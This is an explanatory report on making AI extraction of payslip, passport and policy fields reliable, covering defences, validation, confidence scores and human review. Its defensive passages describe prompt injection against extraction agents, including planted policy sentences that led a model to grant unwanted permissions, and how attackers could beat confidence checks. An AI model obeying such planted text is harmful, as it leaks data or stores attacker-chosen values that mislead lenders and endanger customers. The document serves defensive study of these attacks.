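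CaMeL, another two-model design, has the privileged model write a program for the whole task before the quarantined model reads anything. To write the program, the privileged model needs to know what form each tool's results will take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information, so the researchers had to add it. They describe this as a modest amount of work that only has to be done once. Field extraction should require even less, because the operator has already written a schema.

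Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studies a simpler rule. Before the agent first reads untrusted material, the system permanently removes every tool that planted text could cause the agent to misuse. Dongol proves mathematically that planted text then causes no leak that the agent's normal task wouldn't also allow. The proof assumes, among other things, that each planted instruction triggers only one tool call.

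The agent has to lose its tools as soon as it reads an untrusted email, because it can leak data in any steps before they are removed. After that, it can't use those tools for legitimate work either. Under this rule, the passport agent couldn't have saved the fields it extracted, so ordinary code would have had to save them, as in the loan process. Dongol's proof also covers only leaks, not false values. When a quarantined model reads the document, the attacker can still choose its answer.

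Independent testing gives some support to this general approach. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with attacks that adapted to each defence. Most defences either failed to stop the attacks or made the agent much less useful. Defences that restricted what the agent could do tended to hold up better than those that tried to recognise or filter planted text.

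Field extraction is easier to secure than most of the tasks in these studies. A lender knows before the payslip arrives which fields it needs and where to store them, so it loses little by using a model with no tools. An agent may be useful for irregular cases, such as an application with missing pages. Even then, the model can choose from a short list of actions, such as "request page 2", and ordinary code can carry it out.

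## What validation can and cannot prove about a field

Even when planted text can't reach other customers' records, the software may store an income of 4,300 for an applicant who earns 3,400. Validation gives the lender a chance to catch the wrong value before using it. The five main kinds of check each compare the value with something different. The table applies them to the misread and forged payslips from the fictional loan application, both of which lead to a stored income of 4,300.

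| Check | Example | Misreading | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct form | The income is a number | Passes | Passes |
| Plausible range | The income is between 0 and 50,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Agreement between fields | Gross pay minus deductions equals net pay | Caught | Passes if the forger also changed the gross pay |
| Agreement with the source page | The payslip shows the same income | Caught | Passes |
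| Agreement with an independent source | The tax office has the same income on record | Caught | Caught |

### Correct form

Many systems enforce the form while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that the schema forbids, so the software can only choose from the rest. Red Hat, a software company, describes how this works in vLLM, a program for running language models. The permitted tokens change as the output grows, because the tokens allowed after an opening bracket differ from those allowed after a field's name.

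The software then renormalises the remaining probabilities, scaling them up so that they add up to 100% again. If the permitted tokens have total probability P, a permitted token with probability p gets a new probability of p / P.

Suppose a schema has a field for signs of alteration that permits only "yes" and "no", and each possible answer is one token. The model gives "unclear" a probability of 60%, "no" 30% and "yes" 10%. Constrained decoding removes "unclear" and divides the other two probabilities by their total, 40%, so "no" rises to 75% and "yes" to 25%. The lender will probably see a plain "no", although the model's most probable answer was "unclear". Adding "unclear" to the permitted values would solve this, as long as somebody deals with the unclear cases.

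A field with k permitted values limits an attacker to k choices. This is useful because a field that accepts only "yes" or "no" can't carry another customer's passport number or an instruction for another model. But the attacker may need only one of the permitted values. An applicant with an altered payslip wants the "no" that the schema already allows. If an income can be any whole number from 0 to 50,000, then 46,251 of the 50,001 permitted values (3,750 and above) would get the fictional loan approved.

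Red Hat writes that vLLM guarantees "syntactically and semantically valid JSON", but "semantically valid" goes too far if a reader takes it to mean that the values make sense. Red Hat's example schema requires a person's age to be a whole number, which would allow 900. Its example date pattern requires four digits, two digits and two digits, so 2026-99-99 would pass.

### Plausible range

A range check can reject that date and that age. It can also catch some large misreadings of an income. If the lender knows that people in the applicant's job usually earn between 2,500 and 5,000 a month, the check would flag the 10,200 that results from reading three months' pay as one month's, but it would accept 4,300.

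Range checks work best against accidental errors that push a value outside the limits, such as a missing decimal point. Someone who falsifies a value on purpose can choose one inside the range, and narrowing the range would flag too many honest applicants.

### A passport's check digit

Some documents carry a number whose only purpose is to reveal reading errors. The machine-readable lines of a passport include check digits, each calculated from other characters in those lines. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets out the method in *Specifications Common to all MRTDs* (machine-readable travel documents).

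A passport shows a date of birth of 27 July 1952 as 520727. The software multiplies the digits in turn by the repeating weights 7, 3 and 1.

| Digit | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 35 | 6 | 0 | 49 | 6 | 7 |

The products add up to 103. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3, so the check digit is 3. If OCR reads the first digit as 6, the sum becomes 110 and the remainder 0, which doesn't match the 3 on the passport.

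The check catches every case in which OCR misreads one digit as another, because the error changes the sum by 7, 3 or 1 times the difference between the digits, which is never a multiple of 10. Passport numbers can also contain letters, which count as 10 for A up to 35 for Z, and the check misses some misread letters. G counts as 16, so reading it as a 6 changes the sum by a multiple of 10 and leaves the remainder the same. An S (28) read as an 8 also passes.

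Swapping two neighbouring digits that differ by 5 doesn't change the check digit. The date 520727 has two such pairs, and swapping one or the other gives 520277 or 520772. Both still have a check digit of 3, but a simple date check would reject them because no month has 77 or 72 days.

ICAO says check digits are meant to verify that readers have interpreted the data correctly. They can't prove that a passport is genuine, because the method for calculating them is public. A forger can make the holder ten years younger by changing the birth date from 520727 to 620727, then recalculate the check digit and change it to 0.

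### Rules between fields

Most business documents have no check digits, but their figures often have to add up. Suppose the loan applicant's 3,400 is take-home pay, after deductions of 850 from gross pay of 4,250. If the software misreads the take-home pay as 4,300, subtracting 850 from 4,250 still gives 3,400, which exposes the error. The lender has to extract two extra fields for this check, and a mistake in either will cause a false alarm.

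An article on TechCentral, paid for by the document-processing company SprintHive, gives a similar rule for bank statements: the opening balance plus credits minus debits must equal the closing balance. Suppose an applicant's statement opens at 600, shows credits of 4,300 and debits of 4,000, and closes at 900. If the software skips a debit of 500, the check fails because the calculated balance is 1,400 instead of 900. The rule is good at finding omitted transactions, which leave no obvious gap in a database.

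A rule that checks the balance doesn't show whether the software has classified each transaction correctly. If the credits are a salary of 3,400 and a gift of 900 from a relative, software that treats both as salary will report an income of 4,300, and the balance will still be correct.

Other comparisons have to allow for small differences. A lender might compare the name printed on a passport with the name in the machine-readable lines, but ICAO's rules make the two differ on many genuine passports. D'Artagnan becomes DARTAGNAN, the hyphen in Marie-Elise becomes a filler character, and a country may write Ü as U, UE or UXX. An exact-match check would flag all of these, while a looser check would accept them but might also miss a small misreading.

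An extracted rule can also fail when every value in it is correct. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a university document that lets students register for courses and, in another sentence, forbids them to register after the deadline. The software extracted both rules correctly, but its format could not record the deadline, so they appeared to contradict each other.

### Extracting access rules from policy documents

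Text2NGAC turns an organisation's written policies into rules that a computer can enforce. The rules follow Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a standard from the American agency NIST. A typical rule records a role, an action and a resource, such as "doctors may edit patient records". A wrong value in one of these fields can give people access they shouldn't have.

Habib and colleagues built a verifier for extracted rules. Among other things, it checks whether every policy sentence has led to a rule, whether each role and resource has the right type, and whether any permission conflicts with a prohibition. The last check caught a real error. One sentence in a hospital policy forbids staff to edit a patient's identification number. Another tells staff to enter the number and then "enter or edit demographic information". The model wrongly took "edit" to apply to the number as well, and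 produced a permission that conflicted with the prohibition.

To measure how well the verifier works, the researchers deliberately put faults into correct sets of rules and counted how many the verifier caught. They started with eight kinds of fault, each aimed at one of the verifier's checks, then added four kinds based on mistakes the extraction software had made.

| Fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Eight kinds aimed at the verifier's checks | 915 of 918 (99.7%) |
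| A role treated as a resource, or the reverse | 119 of 120 (99.2%) |
| An action attached to a neighbouring resource | 58 of 60 (96.7%) |
| A permission recorded as a membership | 117 of 120 (97.5%) |
| A specific resource replaced by the category that contains it | 11 of 120 (9.2%) |

The 99.7% is the least informative figure, since the researchers designed those faults to set off the checks. Even so, the original verifier missed all 60 added permissions that had no basis in the text on two of the four document sets. It caught all 60 once the researchers required every permission and prohibition to record the sentence it came from. Requiring a source location is thus a useful check in itself, because a value the software invented may not have one.

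The faults in the last row are the most dangerous. Suppose the policy lets someone view a patient's identification number, but the software records permission to view the whole patient record. The person can then also see the patient's password and security question. The verifier usually accepts the recorded rule because it has the right form, comes from a real sentence in the policy and doesn't conflict with anything.

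Habib and colleagues also counted separately the faults from the second group that look plausible but broaden someone's access. The verifier caught 69 of these 183 faults, or 37.7%. It caught nearly all the faults that attached an action to a neighbouring resource, but missed nearly all those that replaced a resource with a wider category.

A simple extra check flags a permission for a category if its source sentence names something more specific within that category. It flagged 114 of the 120 faults that the verifier had handled badly, along with 2.3% to 5.3% of correct permissions. Someone would have to review the correct ones too, but that is a small amount of extra work for catching errors that the other checks cannot detect.

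### When the source itself is false

A field can match its source and still be wrong, because the source itself may be wrong. Habib and colleagues added 24 adversarial sentences to the policies of a system for managing academic conferences. Some explicitly granted a right that nobody should have, some did so indirectly, and some contained instructions. The researchers call all of these prompt injection, although a sentence that only states a false rule is closer to data injection.

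Of the 24 planted sentences, 16 made the software produce the permission the attacker wanted, and 19 led to a well-formed rule. The verifier accepts these well-formed rules by construction, because it compares each rule with the text, which includes the planted sentence. The more faithfully the software extracts that sentence, the better the rule matches. The sample is small and comes from one kind of document, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

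Another of the paper's tests has a similar limit. The researchers loaded the rules extracted from one set of documents into NIST's access-control software and tried 55 requests, and the software gave the expected answer every time. But the expected answers came from those same rules, so the test shows that the software enforces the rules correctly, as Habib and colleagues acknowledge. The test would also have passed if one of the rules had been a planted permission.

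A lender has the same problem if it checks an income against text the applicant has manipulated, such as parser output containing an invisible digit.

### Agreement between two models

Lenders can also require a second model to return the same value before they accept it. This check misses any mistake that both models make, and two studies have measured how often that happens.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random.

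Models from the same company shared more errors, but models from different companies also shared many. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. Two better models will make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers may catch a smaller share of the mistakes they do make.

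A related measure is closer to what a lender needs to know because it counts the errors that a comparison of two models misses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. For four pairs of models on a set of difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. The paper uses these pairs as illustrations, so the range doesn't show what is typical, but it shows how much the share can depend on the choice of models.

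Suppose each of two models gets 100 fields wrong out of 10,000. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about one field. Now suppose they are both wrong on 40 fields and give the same wrong value on 24 of them.

| Result | Fields |
|---|---|
| Only one model is wrong | 120 |
| Both are wrong, with different values | 16 |
| Both are wrong, with the same value | 24 |
| Both are right | 9,840 |

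The lender would have to review 136 disagreements, and 24 wrong values would get through. That is far fewer than the 100 errors from one model, but far more than would get through if the models' errors were independent.

These figures are invented, and the published ones don't come from document extraction. Two models that make unrelated mistakes when reading an income will rarely produce the same wrong number, because so many are possible. A match is more likely if something misleads both models, such as a year-to-date figure in an unusual place. A lender can remove one shared cause of error by giving one model the parser's text and the other an image of the page.

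Using several models can help with accidental errors. On three of Text2NGAC's four document sets, a single model extracted 80.8% to 84.0% of sentences correctly. The full system, which adds other models for difficult sentences and then refines the results, reached 97.3% to 99.6%.

A second model is less useful for measuring how often the first one is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. To get a reliable error rate, a lender needs a sample of documents for which people have established the correct values.

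### Forged documents that the software reads correctly

If an applicant's payslip is forged, two accurate models will extract the same false income. The figures will also add up if the forger was careful. A bank statement from the same applicant adds little evidence, because someone who can forge one document can forge another to match.

AUSTRAC, Australia's financial crime agency, has found evidence that false income information gets past banks on a large scale. *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders*, which AUSTRAC published in August 2026, describes a joint analysis of data from ten major banks. The analysis found suspected fraudulent loans that could total hundreds of millions of dollars, involving inflated incomes, misrepresented employment, and business activity that was fabricated or could not be verified. AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas,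 said the same warning signs appeared at banks that together cover most of the country's mortgage market, according to The Business Times' *Australian regulator finds mortgage fraud across major banks*.

Thomas also said that suspicious borrowers used shell companies, fake invoicing and falsified payslips to hide where their money came from, according to MPA's *AUSTRAC refers hundreds over alleged mortgage fraud*. Tchetchenian (2026), in *AUSTRAC refers brokers to authorities in mortgage fraud probe*, reports that AUSTRAC has also referred brokers suspected of involvement to authorities and regulators. People forged payslips and invoices long before AI, so the case doesn't show how often the forgers used AI.

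A survey reported in Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* comes closer to measuring the use of AI. Of 1,018 Australian borrowers surveyed online by the research platform OurTop10, 18% said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan, and 6% said they had used it to generate payslips or other proof of income. The headline overstates this result because the questions didn't separate false documents from truthful ones. The 18% could include a self-employed borrower who used AI to lay out an accurate income statement.

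AI makes forgery easier. Karin Verspoor, a computing dean at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that convincing forgeries used to require specialist software or design skills. Mint's *Code wars* reports that soon after Google launched its Nano Banana Pro image generator in November 2025, a technologist in Bengaluru used it to produce convincing replicas of two kinds of Indian identity document. The article also cites the verification company IDfy, which classed nearly 195,000 job candidates as high-risk in a year with 4.9 million checks. IDfy sells such checks, and "high-risk" is its own category, so this isn't an independent count of forgeries.

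### Employers, registers and digital signatures

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 loan applicants forge their payslips, and every forgery passes the checks on form, range, arithmetic and agreement with the page. Then 2% of the accepted payslips are still false. If the lender calls the employers and exposes 16 of the 20, 4 of the remaining 984 are false, or about 0.4%. The call helps because a false income is less likely to pass it than a true one.

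Martin (2026), in *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny*, reports that two Australian broker groups, SFG and AFG, similarly want brokers to verify information at its source instead of relying on documents from clients or on lenders' technology.

A lender can ask the employer to confirm a payslip, but it must get the employer's phone number from a source other than the payslip, or it may call the forger. Shell companies are harder to detect because the person who answers may be part of the fraud. A shell company can even pay the applicant a "salary" from the applicant's own money, so that a genuine bank statement supports the claimed income.

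Tax records are harder for an applicant to influence. Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe* reports that two Australian banking associations support giving lenders access to verified data from the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). OurTop10's head of research also supports this, provided borrowers consent. But consent may mean little if a borrower who refuses can't get a loan. Tax records can also be out of date, and those of self-employed people may repeat what they declared.

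A digital signature lets the lender check a document without contacting anyone. The issuer uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the file's contents. The lender checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the file. *Why Lending Needs A New Trust Model* (Slikker, 2026) recommends qualified electronic seals, a form of digital signature that identifies the organisation behind a document. Slikker runs Digidentity, which has a commercial interest in the technology.

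The "mathematical certainty" he describes covers only who sealed the file and whether it has changed since. An employer can seal a payslip that states a false income. A seal also can't verify a paper payslip or a screenshot, and until most employers use seals, a lender can't treat a missing one as a sign of fraud.

The table compares the methods in three cases.

| Method | Altered payslip from a real employer | False payslip from a shell company | Honest applicant with a recent pay rise |
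|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the employer | Caught | Passes | Passes |
| Tax record | Caught | Caught unless the company reported the same false pay | May cause a false alarm |
| Company register | Passes | Caught only if the company isn't registered | Passes |
| Digital signature | Caught if the employer signs its payslips | Passes if the company has a valid seal | Passes if the employer signs its payslips |

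Tax records look like the best single defence because they can expose both kinds of false payslip. A lender could check them for every applicant and call the employer when they disagree with the payslip, which would resolve most cases involving a recent pay rise.

### Claimed and verified values

The database should show which incomes somebody has confirmed. A simple way to do this is to store a status beside each value. An income from a payslip starts as "claimed" and keeps that status even if it passes every check on form, range and arithmetic. It becomes "verified" only when an independent source supports it.

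Suppose the applicant's claimed income, taken from the forged payslip, is 4,300, and the tax office reports 3,400. The lender stores both figures, each with its source and date. If the lending rule accepts only verified incomes, the lender uses 3,400, calculates a debt-to-income ratio of 44.1%, and refuses the loan.

Only the lender's own code should set the status, and the status must apply to one specific value. Otherwise, an applicant could get an income of 3,400 verified, upload a new payslip showing 4,300, and keep the "verified" label. Any change to the value should reset the status to "claimed".

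Labeling a field "verified" can mislead people who don't know what was checked. In Extract, the British planning tool, officers verify a record by comparing it with the original document. This shows that the record matches the page, but a lender might use the same word to mean that an employer has confirmed an income. Separate labels, such as "matches document" and "confirmed by tax office", would prevent the confusion.

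A calculated value is only as reliable as its least reliable input. If the applicant has a verified income of 3,400 but leaves out a car payment of 300, the claimed debts are 1,200 and the ratio is 35.3%. The lender would approve the loan based on a debt figure that nobody had checked. The ratio should therefore count as claimed until the lender has also verified the debts, for example with a credit reference agency.

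Some honest applicants can't get every value verified. A person who has just moved to the country may have no tax record there, and a new business may have no accounts. Refusing all unverified values would exclude these applicants, while accepting them automatically would make it easy for forgers to get through. The lender can still process applications automatically when the decisive values are verified, and send the rest to staff.

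## Human review of extracted fields

Human review helps only if the reviewer's check can find the fault. Suppose the software has stored an income of 4,300 from a payslip. A reviewer may just read the prefilled value on the screen and click "accept". A more careful reviewer compares it with the income on the payslip. In blind re-entry, the reviewer types the income from the payslip without seeing the AI's answer, and software compares the two entries. An investigator checks whether the payslip itself is genuine, for example by calling the employer.

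| Failure | Confirming the value | Comparing with the page | Blind re-entry | Investigating the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software reads 3,400 as 4,300 | Missed | Caught if the reviewer notices | Caught unless the reviewer makes the same mistake | Caught if the employer states the income |
| The software skips a page of debts | Missed | Caught if the reviewer reads every page | Caught if the reviewer enters every debt | Caught if the investigator checks a credit record |
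| The file shows 3,400 but gives the parser 4,300 | Missed | Caught if the reviewer sees the page | Caught | Caught if the employer states the income |
| The payslip is forged and shows 4,300 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught unless the employer is part of the fraud |
| Someone approves the loan without authority | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Reviewers who confirm an extracted value catch few errors that a range check would miss, because they see only the value. The last failure in the table requires a different check of who had permission to approve the loan.

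*ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in reviews of research literature, recommends more human checking as the consequences of an error grow. A lender could follow the same rule by having staff re-enter an applicant's income and debts, which affect the loan decision most, but only confirm the extracted job title.

### What a confidence score measures

A lender that can't check every field must choose which ones to review. A common method is to give each extracted value a confidence score and send the low-scoring values to staff.

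The simplest confidence score uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the value, usually by averaging their logarithms. This measures how likely the model was to write the value, so if the OCR software has already misread 3,400 as 4,300 with no visible sign of error, the model may copy the wrong number with a probability close to 100%. An operator can also ask the model to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100, or run the extraction several times and count how often the answers agree.

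A useful score ranks correct values above wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The score should also be calibrated, so that about 90% of the values with a score of 90% are correct. To test this, researchers take documents with known answers and sort the extracted values into bands by score. In each band, they compare the average score with the share of correct values. If the scores in a band average 95% but only 80% of the values are correct, the gap is 15 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bands, weighted by the number of values in each band.

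Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help reviewers choose which fields to check. If 73% of all values are correct and the software gives every value a score of 73%, the calibration error is zero, but the scores don't show which values are more likely to be wrong.

### Recent results on invoices

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested these scores on 267 fields that GPT-4o had extracted from real business invoices. GPT-4o got 26.6% of them wrong.

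Kumar also built a combined score, for which the model reads each document in two ways. In one reading, the model must fill in every field, so it tends to invent missing values. In the other, it lists whatever values it finds in the document, so it tends to overlook inconspicuous ones. A small program then estimates the chance that a value is correct, using 40 measurements that include whether the two readings agree, how sharp the image is and the OCR software's confidence score.

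| Score | AUC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| The model's own rating | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Combined score | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| Combined score after recalibration | 0.926 | 0.034 |

At a 50% cut-off, the three simple scores accepted almost every value, right or wrong. The combined score ranked values much better, but its percentages were misleading until Kumar adjusted them using other examples. A program trained only on the OCR measurements did slightly better than one trained only on the model's probabilities, which supports Kumar's view that many errors start with an unreadable document.

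Kumar reports that 99.1% of the values in the highest band were correct. The test set was small, so this must mean one error in roughly 110 values, and the true error rate in the band could plausibly be as high as 4%. Kumar works for the software company Perfios, and the test used one older model. The AUC fell to 0.858 on shop receipts without retraining. A lender would therefore need to test any such score on its own documents before relying on it, as *ARISMA* recommends for AI tools in general.

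### Why a clearly written false value can score high

If a forged payslip shows an income of 4,300 in sharp black type, the model copies it with high probability, and both of Kumar's readings give the same number in the same place. The software has read the document correctly, which is all the score estimates.

An honest applicant who sends a crooked photo of a real payslip may get a lower score than someone who sends a forged one. If the lender reviews only low scores, its staff will spend their time on honest applicants who sent poor photos.

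The score is more useful against some other attacks. An applicant who keeps sending blurred scans in the hope of a favourable misreading also lowers the score. A digit that people can't see may lower it too, because one of Kumar's measurements is whether the extracted value appears in the OCR text of the page. An attacker who plants an instruction could get around that measurement by printing the number 4,300 somewhere on the page.

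A lender can also choose which fields to review by type. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* used Claude to extract 1,873 items from clinical trials and found 98 errors, 79 of them in items about the number of participants. If a lender's own tests also show errors concentrated in one field, staff can check that field every time, whatever its score.

The lender could also review cases in which a likely error would change the decision. For example, it could check every approval that would become a refusal if two digits of the income were swapped. This check would include the fictional applicant, whose income is stored as 4,300.

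### Checking a value that an AI has supplied

People may accept a machine's answer too readily, a tendency called automation bias. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on a task close to field extraction. Each of 2,784 people recruited through a crowdworking website saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and made some wrong.

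Participants caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong and about 77% of those in which the value came from the wrong cell, such as the figure for another year. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although those rules were on the screen. For a lender, a similar error might be a payslip total that includes a bonus the lender doesn't count as regular income. The number matches the page, so the reviewer has to know the rule to see the problem.

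Beck and colleagues also required some participants to type the correct value whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer values, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Among those who had answered an earlier survey, people with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

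The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's answers, so it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to automation bias and how many to difficult tables. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, separates the two. Participants first make an estimate alone, then another with an AI's prediction. The researchers count automation bias only when the first estimate was right and both the prediction and the second estimate were wrong. They also measure anchoring, a shift towards the AI's number even if the person doesn't fully adopt it. A lender could run the same test on its own reviewers with a few hundred old payslips.

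### AI-assisted extraction in medical research

The best comparisons of extraction with and without AI come from systematic reviews, in which researchers collect data from many published studies. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods in six reviews then under way, covering 9,341 data items from 63 studies. In one method, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person checked them, while in the other people did all the work.

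The AI-assisted method got 9.0% of items wrong, compared with 11.0% for people alone. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently. Missing items, which are hard to notice on a review screen, were the most common error with both methods.

In a much smaller pilot reported in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trials. With AI, their accuracy rose from 80% to 85% and their average time per task fell from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds.

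Neither study suggests that people who check an AI's output do worse than people who work without AI. But people also make many mistakes when they extract data manually, so matching their accuracy may be a low standard for loan decisions.

### Entering data twice

Long before they used AI, clinical researchers caught human errors with double data entry, in which two people type the same form independently and a third resolves any differences. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) combined results from papers published between 1978 and 2008 and estimated that 0.29% of fields were wrong after single entry and 0.14% after double entry. These rates mostly come from different studies, so other differences between the studies may account for part of the gap.

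Medical record abstraction, in which someone reads a patient's file and decides what to enter, had an error rate of 6.57%. Working out a self-employed person's income from a year of invoices is closer to this than copying a printed income from a payslip, which is more like typing a form. A lender should therefore expect more human errors with the invoices.

Double entry can also expose poor work at a particular office. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports entry errors in between 0.02% and 2.12% of values at four research sites, and an error rate of 0% after corrections. The 0% rate means that no known differences remained between the entries, but two clerks can still misread the same handwriting in the same way.

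A second person helps less when the task involves interpretation. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 100 people extract data on harmful side effects from clinical trials, then cross-check the results. The study-level error rate fell from 64.7% to 44.9% for drug trials and from 59.9% to 39.5% for trials of other treatments. Cross-checking reduced the error rate by about a third, but it remained high enough that Tang and colleagues suggested a third extraction.

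An AI model can replace the second human reviewer. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people first extracted comparisons of methods from research papers, then GPT-4 checked their entries against the source. A person resolved every disagreement. The researchers chose this order to avoid automation bias, since people made their entries before seeing the model's answer. This order gives up most of the time AI could save, so a lender might use it only for the few fields that decide a case.

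### How far these studies apply to compliance work

The studies of data entry and extraction are fairly good evidence about whether a stored value matches the page. They can't show how well staff detect forgeries, because nobody in them tried to deceive reviewers with a false document.

Errors were also far more common in the emissions experiment than they would be in most lenders' work. Four of the last seven values were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. An employee who has just accepted 99 correct incomes may look less closely at the next one. The experiment was short, and Beck and colleagues note that fatigue might matter more in a longer task.

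But the lender's staff should know the rules better than crowdworkers do, and a payslip is simpler than a clinical trial. The 31% and the error rates of more than 40% could therefore understate how well a trained employee would do with a printed payslip.

### A month with 1,000 errors

Suppose that in a month, a lender's software makes 1,000 errors that would each change a decision. The lender selects 60% of them for review, so its staff see 600. If the staff catch 80% of those, they stop 480 errors. They miss 120 and never see the other 400, so 520 wrong decisions go ahead.

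The 80% figure is a reasonable guess for a simple comparison. It is close to the 82% for wrong digits in the emissions experiment, and Garza and colleagues cite work in other fields where human inspectors erred 16.4% to 30% of the time.

Even if reviewers caught all 600 errors sent to them, the 400 they never see would still pass. A second reviewer who independently caught 80% of the 120 errors the first one missed would stop 96 more and leave 424. If the lender instead selected 90% of the errors for review and kept one reviewer with the same catch rate, only 280 would pass.

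Selecting more errors for review usually means selecting more correct values too. If the lender must send staff 10,000 fields to include those 600 errors, and each field takes 48 seconds (the average for the later tables in the emissions experiment), the review takes 133 hours. A manager with only 60 hours of staff time must either send fewer fields or have staff spend less time on each one.

The monthly average can also hide a successful attack. Suppose 900 of the errors are accidental and 100 come from applicants who have learned to make false values score high. The lender's overall figures in the next table are the same as before.

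| Source of error | Errors | Selected for review | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 900 | 595 | 479 | 421 |
| Targeted attack | 100 | 5 | 1 | 99 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 480 | 520 |

The lender would still calculate that it selects 60% of errors for review and catches 80% of those, but 99 of the 100 attackers would get their loans. In practice, its figures would probably look even better, because it would never learn about most of the forged payslips.

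### What a random sample can show

A lender that selects records for review by score learns little about those with high scores. It can find out how many errors they contain by having staff thoroughly check a random sample of records.

Suppose staff check 300 random records and find no errors. If a share *p* of all records is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. A higher error rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time, and statisticians call 1% the upper 95% bound. Dividing 3 by the number of records checked gives a quick estimate of this bound.

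A bound of 1% still allows up to 1,000 wrong records in 100,000. To lower the bound to 0.1%, staff would have to check about 3,000 records without finding an error.

The calculation also assumes that staff catch every error in the sample. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises to about 1.2%. To estimate how many payslips are forged, staff would also have to contact the 300 employers.

A small sample is also unlikely to catch a rare attack. If 100 of 100,000 applications contain a targeted false value, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including any of them. Random checks still have an advantage over score-based checks, because an applicant can't avoid them by making a better forgery. This works only if the lender's own system selects applications after they are submitted, and every application has a chance of being selected.

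The lender can measure its reviewers separately by mixing some cases with known errors into their work. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading such cases through the whole task. The lender has to keep these cases out of the real database, or the test will add errors to it.

### Showing the page and separating duties

The review screen should show the page itself, with the source location marked, because the parser's text may include digits that are invisible on the page. Marking the location saves the reviewer from searching, but it can draw attention away from the rest of the document. Someone checking a debt total therefore needs to open every page, including any the software didn't use.

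Separating duties means dividing steps among different people when one person doing them all could commit fraud. A broker who earns a commission on a loan has a reason to accept a high income, so another person should confirm it. The reviewer's account may be allowed to correct the income but shouldn't be allowed to approve the loan. Otherwise a dishonest reviewer could change 3,400 to 4,300 and approve the loan alone, even if the AI had read the payslip correctly. The lender should also record who made each change, since a reviewer's correction can be wrong.

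Beck and colleagues found that participants rejected fewer values when they had to supply the corrections, and suggest another separation, with one group judging whether values are correct and another entering the corrections.

### Independence and enough time

Some results are much more encouraging than the crowdworkers'. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, a study of eye patients' records, manual review was 82.3% accurate and AI-assisted review 97.1%. The reviewers appear to have improved on the AI's work. On basic items, the error rate was 3.5% for the AI alone and 1.1% for assisted review. On advanced items, such as complications after surgery, the rates were 7.4% and 4.4%.

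Careful checking takes time. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* tested an older extraction tool. Reviewers needed a median of 16.4 minutes to extract a trial's data by hand, while checking and correcting the tool's output took 13.8 minutes. If a lender allows almost no time for review, staff will probably accept the extracted fields without checking them. The Veterans Affairs review had a similar weakness, since staff in earlier rounds sometimes had only hours to defend a contract.

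The case for human review is therefore strongest when the reviewer forms an answer before seeing the AI's, has time to read the document, and gains nothing from a particular result. Such a reviewer doesn't share the software's vulnerability to planted instructions or hidden text. There is still little direct evidence comparing this approach with checking an AI's answer. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of the two methods, with results planned for publication in 2026.

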